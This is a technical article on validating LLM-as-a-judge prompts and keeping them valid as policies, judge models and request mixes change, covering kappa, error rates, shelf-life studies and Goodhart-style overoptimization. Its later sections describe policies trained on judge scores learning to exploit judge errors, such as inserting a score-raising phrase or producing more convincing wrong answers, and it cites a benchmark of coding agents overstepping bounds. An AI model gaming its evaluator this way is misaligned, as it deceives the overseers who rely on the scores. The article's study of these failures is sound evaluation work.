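# Keeping a validated AI judge prompt valid as policies and judge models change

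## What validating a judge prompt establishes

A judge prompt is a set of instructions for grading text with a general-purpose language model. It contains a description of the task, an explanation of what counts as good or bad, often a few graded examples, and an instruction to give a verdict. The model that reads the prompt is the judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The text usually comes from another language model, called the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the system being trained.

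hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, prints a real judge prompt from Honeycomb, a company that sells software-monitoring tools. Honeycomb had built an assistant that turns a plain-English request into a database query, and it needed to know how often the queries were any good. The prompt contains a description of the query language, some guidelines and three worked examples, each with a request, a query, an expert's critique and an outcome of "good" or "bad". In one of them the user wants the slowest trace (the record of one operation as it passes through a system). The query finds the longest duration but never groups the results by trace, so the expert marked it bad. The judge must write its own critique before it gives a verdict. When the criteria in such a prompt form an explicit list, sometimes with weights, the list is a rubric.

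Some judges grade one output at a time, as Honeycomb's did, while others compare two outputs and pick the better one. The simplest use of either kind is evaluation, in which a team runs the judge over a few thousand outputs and reports the share that pass. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, note that such figures feed into decisions about which model to release. A team can also have the policy write several answers to each request and keep the one with the highest score, or use the judge to remove bad examples before fine-tuning. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A judge's mistakes distort the reported figure when it is used for evaluation, but they change what the system produces in the other three uses.

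### How a team validates one

Teams usually validate a judge prompt by comparing its verdicts with people's, because sounding sensible isn't enough to make a prompt trustworthy. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, recommends that a trusted expert label 100 to 200 outputs as pass or fail for each kind of failure the judge has to catch. These labelled outputs are the validation set. Between 10 and 20% of them may appear in the prompt as examples. Another 40 to 45% form a development set. The team runs the judge on this set, reads the cases where it disagrees with the expert, revises the prompt and runs it again. The team doesn't look at the rest until it has finished revising, then uses them for one final test.

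Held-out labels matter because every revision leaks information about the development labels into the prompt. If a team rewrites its prompt ten times to fix ten disagreements, the judge will agree better with those labels whether or not the prompt captures the expert's standard. This happens even if none of the development examples appears in the prompt.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, adds a step before this. Several experts label the same outputs, and if they disagree too often, the team refines the rubric before continuing. The majority label then becomes the standard, and the judge gets the same rubric that the experts used.

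At Honeycomb, the loop took three rounds to bring the judge above 90% agreement with the company's expert, Phillip Carter. Carter said that reading the judge's critiques showed him he had been handling edge cases inconsistently. So his own judgments, which the judge was being compared against, had started to change before the validation was finished.

### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

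Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which judge and human give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two graders who both pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the percent agreement written as a fraction, and $P_e$ is how often the two graders would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

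*Edit Recommendation* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the edits that users will ask for. A human annotator, who could not see the judge's verdicts, checked 50 pairs that the judge had called a match and 50 that it had not, and agreed with the judge on 93 of the 100. An annotator who answered at random would agree with the judge on about half the pairs, so $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.93 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.86. For comparison, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies that reported one.

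Kappa is unreliable when one label is rare. Suppose 98 of 100 outputs are harmless and a judge passes all 100. Agreement is 98% and kappa is exactly 0, which is fair because the judge caught neither harmful output. But a judge that makes only a few mistakes in identifying the two harmful outputs can also score near 0. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, the judge model Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but about −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, although raw agreement on those two was high. Near-zero kappas like these mostly reflect how rare the violations were.

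For a pass/fail judge, the two error rates are more informative. If "pass" is the positive verdict, the false-positive rate is the share of human-labeled bad outputs that the judge passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of human-labeled good outputs that it fails. Many safety teams count a violation as the positive, which swaps the two names, so each reported rate needs a note of which verdict counts as positive.

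A judge with higher percent agreement can still miss more violations. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges assess 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contain a real violation. Judge B has the higher agreement, 90% against 85%, but it misses 36 violations while Judge A misses 20. Judge A also raises more false alarms, 133 against 69. A team that screens for rare harm would probably want Judge A, but would have chosen Judge B if it had relied on percent agreement. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share correct among violations and the share correct among everything else. Judge A scores 0.81 on this measure and Judge B scores 0.75. Giving both groups equal weight is also a choice, and a team for which false alarms are a serious problem might reasonably disagree with it.

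The error rates also show what a judge does to a headline score. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, the rate that the judge reports is on average

$$\theta\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}.$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a judge with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%. A policy with a true score of 50% gets 60% from this judge, and one with a true score of 90% gets 84%, so a real gain of 40 points appears as 24. Lee and colleagues correct for this by using the two error rates to estimate the true score from the judge's score. The correction works as long as the error rates measured on the validation set still hold for the outputs now being scored.

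The natural standard for how well a judge should agree with people is how well people agree with one another. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), judges matched the human labels 88% of the time (kappa 0.76), while the two annotators matched each other 93% of the time (kappa 0.85), so the judges had some room to improve. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human on a fine-grained coding task, but two human experts reached only 0.54. A better judge prompt would not have helped much there, since the categories were hard to apply.

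### Consistency and validity

A judge that gives the same verdicts when run twice is consistent, but a team needs it to be valid, meaning that its verdicts are right. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is consistent but not valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences and argues that the adoption of LLM judges has outpaced scrutiny of either property.

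*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest direct test, in which 21 judge models from nine providers made about 541,000 judgments on three public benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. Every judge got the same comparison template and ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least random.

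A judge can give highly consistent verdicts and still favor answers because of their position. Norman and colleagues measured consistency by repeating each judgment three to five times and computing a test–retest coefficient, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency, 0.992, but also the worst position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for consistency and 0.125 for position bias.

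Ties may be inflating that bias figure. Norman and colleagues also report that swapping the order changed 19% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts on MT-Bench. Without ties, flips at that rate could move the first slot's share at most about 0.095 away from one half, which is only half the reported bias. The flip rate is easier to interpret and high enough to be a problem, and it rose to 37% on the harder JudgeBench. A judge can still be consistent without this bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistency of 0.958 and a position bias of 0.004, and the two models that showed the bias are cheap ones from spring 2025.

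Norman and colleagues also found that percent agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, explains only part of this gap. Their percent agreement also leaves out the comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. With three equally common labels (first better, second better, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, but they report about 0.48. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the ties, which are difficult cases. A team that repeats the warning should check which items each of its own figures covers.

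From these results they distil a minimum protocol to follow before deployment:

1. Report kappa, or the related Krippendorff's alpha, beside any percent agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the judge model really runs again.
4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one that rests on preferences and one that rests on correctness.
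5. Where consistency exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The cut-offs in the last step are rules of thumb. The fourth step has the strongest evidence. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human labels on 84% of MT-Bench and 66% of JudgeBench, and its rank among the 21 judges fell from fifth to near the bottom. For a team with its own judge prompt, the outputs that matter are the ones its own policy produces, and public benchmarks are at best a stand-in for them.

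### What the measured number depends on

All of this can go into one expression. Let $x$ be a request, drawn from a distribution $D$ of requests, and let $y$ be the output that policy $\pi$ gives to it. Let $J_{m,p}(x,y)$ be the verdict of judge model $m$ under prompt $p$, and $H(x,y)$ the verdict of the human standard. Agreement is then

$$A(D,\pi,m,p,H)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{J_{m,p}(x,y)=H(x,y)\}\big].$$

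$A$ is how often the judge and the human give the same verdict on the policy's answers to randomly drawn requests. The false-positive rate is how often the judge passes outputs that people fail. A validation set estimates $A$ for one setting of its five arguments, and changing any of them can change $A$.

A judge's measured agreement depends on the mix of requests in the validation sample. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models handle new Korean words, validated one judge on 150 judgments and found 81% agreement overall. Agreement was 91% when the policy had seen only the word and 72% when it had also seen the word in use. If nine-tenths of the sample had been of the second kind, agreement would have been about 74% with the same judge and prompt.

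A judge's accuracy can depend on which policy wrote the answers, even when the questions stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports how well one judge model, Mistral Large, graded two policies' answers to the same biology questions. The paper measures this with Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, so a J of 0 means the verdicts carry no information. J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's, and the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Validating the judge only on Qwen's answers would not have revealed how poorly it graded Gemma's.

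To test the effect of changing the judge model, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the prompt and answers fixed and switched from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. They add that a score also depends on sampling settings and on the parser, the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's text, so $m$ and $p$ stand for a whole pipeline. The prompt's effect needs no separate proof, since the revision loop would be pointless without it.

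Of the things a validation result depends on, people most easily forget the human standard. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95% of claims and with another on 80 to 90%. The annotators labelled different claims, which may account for some of the gap. But one of the judges, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the more lenient annotator accepted, and a different annotator would have produced a different validation result.

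A judge prompt can lose its validation even if no one edits it. New kinds of request change $D$, and a new version of the policy changes $\pi$. Training the policy on the judge's scores also changes $\pi$, and pushes it towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. A provider's update to the judge model or a switch to a cheaper one changes $m$. A new expert changes $H$, as does the same expert changing their mind. When the model is updated, hamel.dev recommends repeating the whole process and measuring the results.

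## How agreement moves when requests and outputs change

Suppose a team keeps its judge model, judge prompt and human standard fixed, and nobody trains on the scores or uses them to pick outputs, since either would introduce a separate problem. Meanwhile, the product gains users, people make new kinds of requests, and a better policy replaces the old one every few months. Only $D$ and $\pi$ change, but agreement can still change a lot.

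### A different mix of outputs

Most judges are good at some kinds of output and bad at others. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the outputs, and the judge agrees with people on a fraction $a_k$ of that kind, then overall agreement is the weighted average

$$A=\sum_k w_k\,a_k.$$

A judge's agreement can fall when the mix of outputs changes, even if the judge would still give each old output the same verdict. For example, a judge might be right on 95% of ordinary outputs but only 20% of a rare kind, such as accurate answers that leave out a vital warning. When the rare kind makes up 2% of outputs, agreement is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 93.5%. If new customers raise that share to 40%, agreement falls to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%.

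The team would probably not have noticed the problem from the validation set, because a final test set of 50 outputs contains one output of the rare kind on average and has a 36% chance of containing none.

Strong judges can also be less accurate on some kinds of output than on others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted known types of error in answers and tested seven judge models on each type. On 245 items that at least one judge had misjudged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, at 89.7% against 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But on answers whose only fault was an omission, Sonnet's accuracy was 59.2%, about 11 points below Haiku's. If a team's outputs shifted towards omissions, Haiku could become the more accurate judge for them.

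If the team measures agreement separately for each kind of output, it can update its estimate of $A$ when the mix changes by putting the new shares into the formula, without collecting more labels. This works only for kinds of output the team has separated, and only while the judge's accuracy within each kind stays the same.

### A different share of bad outputs

A better policy produces fewer bad outputs, and this alone changes what a judge's verdicts mean. Consider a judge with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the bad outputs) and 90% specificity (it passes 90% of the good ones). Here is what happens to 1,000 outputs when the share of bad ones drops from 50% to 5%:

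| | 50% bad | 5% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Good outputs flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are bad | 90% | 32% |

Agreement stays at 90% because the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, but kappa falls because chance agreement ($P_e$) rises. In the second column, people call 5% of outputs bad and the judge flags 14%, so $P_e$ is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43. The last row matters most to whoever reads the flagged outputs, since two out of three are now false alarms.

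Lee and colleagues point out that when the share of bad outputs changes, the probability that a flagged output is bad generally changes too, even if the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same. If the judge now flags 14% of outputs, a team that carried over "90% of flagged outputs and 10% of passed outputs are bad" from validation would estimate the new share of bad outputs as 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1, or about 21%, when the true share is 5%. The correction based on error rates gives the true share, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 5%.

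### The shelf-life experiment

Both examples assume that the judge's accuracy on a given kind of output stays fixed. A newer policy may break that assumption by writing answers that are harder to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by changing the distributions of questions and responses one at a time.

They used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Every question has a known answer, which they used in place of human labels. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, their pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, fell into two clear groups. Weak generators, such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.17 to 0.26. Strong ones, mostly newer or larger, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama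 3.3 70B, scored 0.42 to 0.50.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models as judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B), once on answers from weak generators and once on answers from strong ones. They tried three training recipes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the judge to imitate good judgments written by GPT-4o; direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer good judgments over bad ones; and the two combined. For each question, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator and had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The weak and strong test sets contained the same questions, none of which had appeared in training.

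The ranges below, in percentage points, follow from the raw accuracies in the study. They cover nine judges on mathematics and six on MMLU-Pro.

| Measure | What it subtracts | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Weak-trained judge: accuracy on strong answers minus accuracy on weak answers | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | On strong answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
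| BackCompatibility | On weak answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | Strong-trained judge: accuracy on weak answers minus accuracy on strong answers | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. The average loss on mathematics was 3.6 points. The largest loss was for Mistral Small 24B with the combined recipe, which fell from 71.4% to 65.2%, while the same model trained on strong answers scored 71.1% on strong answers. With about 2,500 pairs in each test set, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so most of the individual MMLU-Pro losses are within noise, although accuracy fell in all six cases.

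The loss may have occurred because strong answers are harder for anyone to judge, or because the judges' training had gone stale. Singh and colleagues also tested the three models with only a prompt, before any fine-tuning, and they lost 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points on mathematics. These models had no training as judges to go stale, so the strong answers must have been harder. However, they scored only 28% to 41%, not far above chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. Staleness matters too, because judges trained on strong answers usually did better on strong answers than on weak ones, which difficulty can't explain.

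Retraining on strong answers always helped. On mathematics it added 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two recipes, with little loss on the old answers. Singh and colleagues write that larger judges gain more, citing 7.6 points for Mistral Small 24B with DPO. But their table lists 4.4 points for that judge, almost the same as the 4.3 for Ministral 8B, so the mathematics results don't really support the claim.

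They also tried continual training, in which a judge already trained on weak answers with DPO is trained for one more pass on strong ones. They conclude that this adapts the judge to both in a more balanced way. The gap between weak and strong answers shrank for all three models, but partly because two of them got worse on weak answers. Mistral Small 24B gained 0.7 points on strong answers and lost 1.7 on weak ones, while Ministral 8B gained nothing on strong answers and lost 1.1 on weak ones. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved, from 33.9% to 37.2% on strong answers, but training it on strong answers from the start gave 40.9%. It helps to track both accuracies alongside FutureProof, because the gap can shrink when a judge gets worse on weak answers.

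Singh and colleagues also compared how judges did on fresh answers to questions from the training set and fresh answers to unseen questions. Nearly every judge did worse on the unseen questions, by up to 10.2 points for Mistral Small 24B on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the same models' scores differed by less than 2 points between the two sets, so the judges had partly learned the questions themselves. A judge that is prompted but not fine-tuned mostly avoids this problem, though examples in the prompt and repeated revision against a development set can have a similar effect.

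### Prompted judges and stronger policies

The shelf-life study mainly covers fine-tuned judges and uses questions with known answers. Most teams with a judge prompt have done no fine-tuning, so the closest match to their situation is the study's untrained judges, which lost a few points. Other work suggests the loss can be much bigger.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then prompted each model to mark all the models' answers as correct or incorrect. The stronger the model that wrote a wrong answer, the less often judges rejected it. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty don't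 explain this. Judges accepted right answers at a high rate, which rose slightly with the strength of the model that wrote them. The pattern held for two judges that reason at length before answering, for a much larger judge and for other judge prompts.

The likely reason is that weak models make mistakes that are easy to see. They contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or stop before giving an answer. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its answer looks correct. When Zhou and colleagues had another model check about 99,000 wrong answers for visible errors of this sort, it found fewer in the stronger models' answers.

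Harder requests mainly raise a judge's false-negative rate, meaning it rejects more correct answers, unlike a stronger policy, which mainly raises the false-positive rate. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own solution is more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard.

Overall agreement can rise even when the judge rejects a smaller share of wrong answers. Suppose the old policy is right half the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. Agreement is 81.5%. The new policy is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 98% of its right answers but rejects only 17% of its wrong ones. Agreement rises to 89.9%, so a team tracking only agreement would think its judge had improved, but the judge now accepts 83% of wrong answers, up from 32%. The rejection rates are the ones Zhou and colleagues measured for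 Qwen 2.5 72B, and the other figures are made up for illustration.

Some of this may be easy to fix. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same rise in false positives on three coding benchmarks, but traced it to the cutoff for verifiers that give a numerical score. A cutoff chosen for a weaker generator is too lenient for a stronger one. A team can raise it, but needs some labelled outputs from the new policy to know by how much. This fix doesn't work for a judge that returns only "pass" or "fail", because it has no cutoff to move. Using several judges may not help much. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges.

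A judge can also underrate a stronger policy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. This understated the accuracy of models better than the judge, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which often shared the judge's mistakes. This bias is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest, probably because grading against the judge's own answers is stricter than asking whether a solution looks right. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for every pair of judge and policy.

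That advice matters most when the new policy is the judge's own model or a closely related one. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without knowing who had written them. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof grader built on OpenAI's o3. Its error rate ranged from 16.9% to 28.9% depending on which model had written the proof, and was highest on o3's own proofs.

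A strong enough judge can stay accurate as outputs change, at least for a while. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 graded proofs by o3 and other models with 89.3% accuracy, against 90.4% for human graders, a difference well within the margin of error. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that Google's automatic grader for olympiad proofs also stayed fairly close to expert grades, with correlations on advanced problems of 0.93 across 14 public models and 0.87 across 170 internal systems. But that grader is given a reference solution and marking guidelines, which many judge prompts lack, and averaging scores over 30 problems hides many of its mistakes on single proofs.

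### When people are the only standard

Evidence is thinner for tasks without an answer key, which make up much of what teams ask judges to grade. For safety, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on those of other models. For long agent tasks, *DSArena* (2026) compared three judge models from late 2026 with human votes on 500 pairs of data-science reports. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro agreed with people 66% to 67% of the time. The judges favored agents that made more tool calls and generated more files, and did so more strongly than people did. These results suggest that using a recent judge model doesn't guarantee high agreement on a new kind of task. They aren't evidence of a decline, because there is no earlier figure for the same judges on easier work.

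The closest thing to a before-and-after test with human labels comes from fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) started with a group of prompted judges whose scores correlated with human ratings at 0.644 on older stories, written by people and by models from around 2023. That correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same stories to choose which judge would score which quality. They then ran the judges on 60 pairs of newer stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model that was not. Seven readers gave the reasoning model 55.2% of their votes, but the judges preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs. Readers leaned towards DeepSeek-V3 over the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but the judges chose R1 in 19 of those 20 pairs.

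Not all of this comes from the judges. The newer stories were much closer in quality than the older ones, and any two readers agreed on which story was better only 52% of the time, barely more than chance, so no judge could have agreed closely with all seven readers. But the judges' choices went almost entirely one way, whereas a judge that was merely unsure would have split them. The judges gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may explain part of their preference for GPT-5 over GPT-4o, though the DeepSeek stories hardly differed in sentence length. As policies improve and people find their outputs harder to tell apart, a team also needs to measure how well people agree on the new outputs to know how much of the lost agreement comes from the judge.

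## Why selecting on the judge's score inflates it

A validation set is usually a random sample of the policy's outputs, so it shows the judge's typical errors, but not its errors on outputs selected for their high scores. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to each request and the team keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection). An answer can score highest because it is good, because the judge overrates it, or both, while the team discards answers the judge underrates. The judge's errors on the kept answers are therefore mostly overestimates, even if its errors average zero across all 16.

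Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. In machine learning, the score used for selection is called the proxy score. The reference score is a more trusted score of the same outputs, from people or a stronger judge. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy score so far that the reference score levels off or falls. Reinforcement learning on the judge's scores applies the same selection more strongly.

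### The best of 16 answers

In the simplest case, the judge's score $S$ is the true quality $Q$ plus an independent error $E$, and $Q$ and $E$ each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, a figure that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses in its model of selection. So the top of 16 scores averages about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

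Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}=\frac{s}{2}.$$

The kept answers have a mean quality of 1.25 and a mean error of 1.25. A team that trusted the judge's score would think it had gained 2.50, twice the real gain. Selection still helped, since a randomly chosen answer has a mean quality of 0. Even a perfect judge would have reached only 1.77.

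An ordinary validation would not have revealed this. Over all the answers, the judge's mean error is 0, its scores correlate with quality at 0.71, and it prefers the better of two random answers 75% of the time. Among the kept answers, the mean error is 1.25 and the correlation is only about 0.48. The judge hasn't changed, but the kept answers all have high scores, so differences in their scores reveal less about differences in quality.

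Selection affects a pass/fail judge similarly. Suppose the judge passes 20% of wrong answers, and every answer the policy gives to a particular problem is wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one answer passes rises from 20% with one answer to 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, with 16.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this inflation by having a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them itself. Hidden unit tests showed which programs worked. For a single program, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. For the program the judge picked out of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. This small rise suggests that the judge couldn't tell working programs from broken ones for the same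 problem, or that few problems had both kinds. A judge with 8 billion parameters still had a gap of 38 points.

The winner's curse also affects teams that choose between prompts. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. When the set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Picking the best of many judge prompts on a small development set inflates the winner's score in the same way, which is another reason to keep held-out labels. More labels reduce this inflation because it comes from the small sample, but they don't remove the judge's own errors, which best-of-n selects for.

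### What makes quality fall

If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, selecting from more answers always improves quality, but with diminishing returns. Quality can fall if very large errors are too common, or if the errors depend on features of the answer.

For an example of the first, suppose a judge measures quality perfectly except for one answer in a thousand, where a phrase unrelated to quality adds 20 points to the score.

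| Answers per request | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Mean quality of the kept answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer from 1,000 instead of 100 makes the result worse, because the winner is then usually an answer of ordinary quality that contains the phrase. A random validation set of 200 answers would have an 82% chance of containing no answer with the phrase.

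A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about error in reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people prefer. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, quality can keep rising as the policy being trained moves further from where it started. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score from the reward model while barely differing from the starting policy and having no more quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines whether extra optimization is merely useless or does harm.

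Most judge prompts use a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, so the errors in their scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Selecting on the score would still favor answers containing the phrase in the example if the phrase earned them a 10 and good answers rarely got one.

Errors that depend on the output are probably the bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so they attribute the falls in quality seen in earlier experiments to a link between error and quality. It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, the judge makes errors only on outputs of middling quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs that got lucky, so strong selection stops finding the best ones. (They put the limit at average quality, but the calculation gives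 the top of the middling range.)

These problems are all cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. The best-of-16 example shows the regressional form, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. No measure avoids this effect entirely, but the effect doesn't by itself lower quality.

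The extremal form occurs when a relationship that held in the observed range breaks down outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping. Length can also illustrate the causal form. Informative answers tend to be long, so length and quality are correlated, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

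In the adversarial form, an agent with its own aims acts on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this form, named after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A reward gives the agent a reason to raise the measure in a way nobody had considered. Training a policy model on a judge's scores fits this description, even if the policy model has no aim beyond the score.

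Training is also more dangerous than selection because it can make rare errors common. Best-of-n can choose only from what the policy already writes, and it makes any output at most n times as frequent. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so if a phrase raises the score, the policy can learn to put it in every answer. Zhou found that wrong answers became more convincing to the judge during training.

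### How far a policy can be pushed

To study overoptimization, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual choice is the KL divergence, the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the starting policy to produce them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n it follows directly from n, provided there are no tied scores:

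$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the reference score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized a policy against those, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in reference score:

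$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. $a$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak:

- For best-of-n, $a-2bd=0$, so the peak is at $d=a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. The gain is gone at twice that distance.
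- For reinforcement learning, $a-b\log d-b=0$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The gain is gone at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

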